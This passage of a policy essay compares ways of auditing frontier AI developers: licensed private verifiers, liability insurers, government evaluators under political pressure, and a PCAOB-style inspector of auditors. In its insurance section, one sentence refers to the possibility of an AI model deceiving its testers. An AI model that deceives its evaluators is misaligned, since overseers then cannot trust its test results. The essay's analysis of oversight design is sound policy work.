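The threat of losing the protection may not be strong enough to deter developers from choosing a lenient certifier. If the protection is worth $100 million to a developer and a lenient certifier saves it $10 million, choosing the lenient one is profitable unless the chance of losing the protection is above 10 per cent. Officials may also hesitate to punish innocent companies. And once several developers share a certifier, they all have a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes.

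In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that competition for clients would make verifiers lenient, as it did with credit rating agencies. Weil thinks a legal shield makes this worse because it gives developers reason to do only what earns the shield, even if another precaution would prevent more harm. Weil also sees a contradiction in the case for licensing. Its supporters want private verifiers because governments lack expertise, yet they rely on governments to notice when a verifier is too lenient.

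Hadfield and Clark concede that there may be too few developers to support several regulators, and that governments will still need more technical staff. They cite the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which followed years of underfunded oversight by the American aviation regulator. But they argue that checking a few private regulators takes fewer experts than regulating a whole industry directly.

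That reply is fairly convincing on expertise, because a government that could not write detailed safety rules for AI might still be able to pay a second team to repeat a verifier's tests. But Weil's point about clients still holds, because a verifier that barely keeps its licence can win business by being the easiest to satisfy.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* shows that supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) disagree about how much choice of auditor developers should have. Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs and says it takes no money from corporations. It calls OpenAI's proposal the weakest of the three it compares, because developers would hire their own auditors, who would need no government licence and have no protections for their financial independence. Fathom considers it an open question whether there should be one IVO or several.

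A single IVO would end auditor shopping, but it could also become complacent, and nobody could compare its work with a rival's. Verifiers could instead compete for assignments from a public fund. They would still have a reason to develop better tests, but they would have to impress the fund rather than the developers.

### Insurers

Weil proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance and having the insurers verify their safety. Insurers have to pay the claims if they underestimate the risk, and they lose clients to cheaper rivals if they overestimate it. They could employ the same experts as an IVO or hire an outside evaluator. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers had enough money to pay claims, neither of which requires knowledge of AI.

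For example, suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage, and a careless one has a 3 per cent chance. Before the insurer's costs and profit are added, their annual premiums should be $20 million and $60 million. An insurer that mistook the careless developer for the careful one would lose $40 million a year on average, so it would have good reason to pay for a thorough audit. The careless developer could save $40 million a year in premiums by becoming careful.

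A developer could still shop for the cheapest insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money. The incentive is weaker for the insurer's employees, because someone who earns a bonus for selling policies this year may leave before the claims arrive.

Supporters of IVOs point out that manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their products and people still trust its mark. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down, and that it earned its authority while it answered to them. Weil thinks manufacturers can pay for the tests now because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want it to be safe, whereas AI models can hurt people who have never used them.

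UL's history shows that a certifier can keep its good reputation after the companies it tests start paying it, but it is weak evidence that a new certifier could earn one while they pay it. Germany's history is less reassuring. Koivula and Tlaie recount that the first TÜV grew out of an association that businessmen founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded in 1865. But the TÜV companies that assessed PIP's factory and the Brumadinho dam worked for the companies they inspected and had not promised to pay for any damage.

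The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, may be a closer model for AI. The institute rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys. Insurers care about pedestrian safety because they pay when a driver they cover injures someone.

Insurance does much less to discourage the largest catastrophes, because no insurer could pay for them. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and the developer's policy covers $5 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the insurer expects to lose only $5 million, so even an accurate premium would reflect just 0.5 per cent of the expected harm.

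Weil accepts this limit and suggests several ways to reduce it:

- Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.
- All frontier developers would share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do.
- The government would cover part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism.
- Courts would award extra damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that could have happened.

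Sharing the cost would give developers a reason to watch each other's safety, and it would make much more money available to victims. Government cover needs more care, because an insurer has less reason to investigate risks that taxpayers will pay for. Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary accidents, such as better security and containment, help prevent catastrophes. This is partly true, but an insurer worried about data leaks would have little reason to pay for research into whether a model is deceiving its testers.

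Insurers have recently been reluctant to cover AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Specialist policies cover AI, but their limits are usually $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, far less than the billions a serious accident could cost.

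CSIS gives several reasons for this reluctance. Insurers do not know how often AI will cause losses or how large they could be. They cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had accident records, and that they can charge more when they are unsure. Many of the exclusions concern ordinary businesses that use AI, while Weil's proposal is about the few companies that develop it. But a law cannot make insurers sell a policy they consider too dangerous. If no insurer offered the required cover, developers would have to stop work, and legislators would probably face pressure to lower the minimum.

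Insurers and IVOs could help each other. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs so that insurers can find out whether a customer's safeguards are real. If the insurer chose the IVO, Weil's objection about competition for developers' business would largely disappear. As earlier steps, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, and that AI companies selling to governments have explicit cover for AI risks. They think insurance suits harms from the use of AI better than the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

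### Government evaluators

A government institute doesn't need developers' fees and could have a legal right of access. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly harm outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where auditors needed sensitive information.

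Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could examine companies' management and security, and test models from the outside. The study describes how governments divide this work but does not measure which division produces better audits, so it gives the recommendation only limited support.

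Governments would need many more people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety. The American centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At AVERI's cost per employee, that would pay for 22 people, or perhaps a few more on government salaries.

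The American centre also shows how a government evaluator can come under political pressure. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and is part of the Commerce Department. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

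In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, two former officials said that the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre had lost two directors since April and had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress had begun asking why.

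Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would have no way to notice while the centre publishes nothing.

A government can also lose less than an insurer by misjudging a risk. Its officials may be embarrassed after a disaster, but they do not pay the victims, and a politician who wants fast growth now may have left office by the time a disaster happens. A government could also err in the opposite direction, using a harsh evaluation to punish a company it dislikes for other reasons.

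Congress could make such interference harder by giving the director a fixed term, guaranteeing the centre's budget for several years, and requiring it to publish its findings within a set time. The recent changes at the PCAOB suggest that formal independence alone is not enough. Having several governments test the same models would also help. The White House cannot reorganise the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute could report a danger that the American centre had missed or kept quiet about. This works only if developers keep giving foreign governments access, which they mostly do voluntarily.

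### An inspector of auditors

Changing who pays an auditor does not show whether its verdicts are right. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for AI auditors and check their work. A government would approve the standards, and the non-profit could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. As a non-profit, it could pay more than the civil service, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

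Its accreditation could have several levels, with separate qualifications for specialities such as cybersecurity and biological risks. Specialists without accreditation could still do limited technical work under supervision. Brundage and colleagues would also train university researchers as auditors, since many already have the technical skills. Some of those researchers will hope to work for an AI company later, so the inspector would need rules about moving between auditing and jobs at AI companies.

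An inspector of auditors could start work before anyone settles who should pay for audits, because careless auditors would risk losing the right to conduct them whether a developer, a fund or an insurer paid.

The inspector could order backchecks by a second auditor with the same access. But repeating only a random fifth of audits would be a weak deterrent because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that was lenient with one client would have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a backcheck in any year, and a 33 per cent chance of avoiding one for five years. Repeating part of every audit would be better, as long as the auditor wasn't told in advance which part.

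Repeating AI tests also requires the developer's help. The second auditor needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have changed or withdrawn since the audit. Developers should have to keep a copy of each audited version and give the second auditor access to it. Even a perfect repeat would miss evidence that the developer had hidden from both auditors. To uncover such evidence, Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers.

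Weil's objection to licensed verifiers applies here too, because the inspector needs enough expertise to challenge the auditors and enough independence to withstand powerful companies. A single government could also weaken the inspector by replacing its leaders. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments appoint and remove its board members, that its money come from several sources, and that many board members come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The United States may not want to share control over the auditors of American companies. Each country could still set some of its own standards, which might make the arrangement easier to accept.

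Brundage and colleagues also suggest a first step that needs no new law. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers could pay researchers to assess the quality of existing audits and publish the results. The researchers could not punish a bad auditor, and they would need permission to see confidential evidence. But insurers and large customers could refuse to rely on auditors who denied the researchers access to that evidence.
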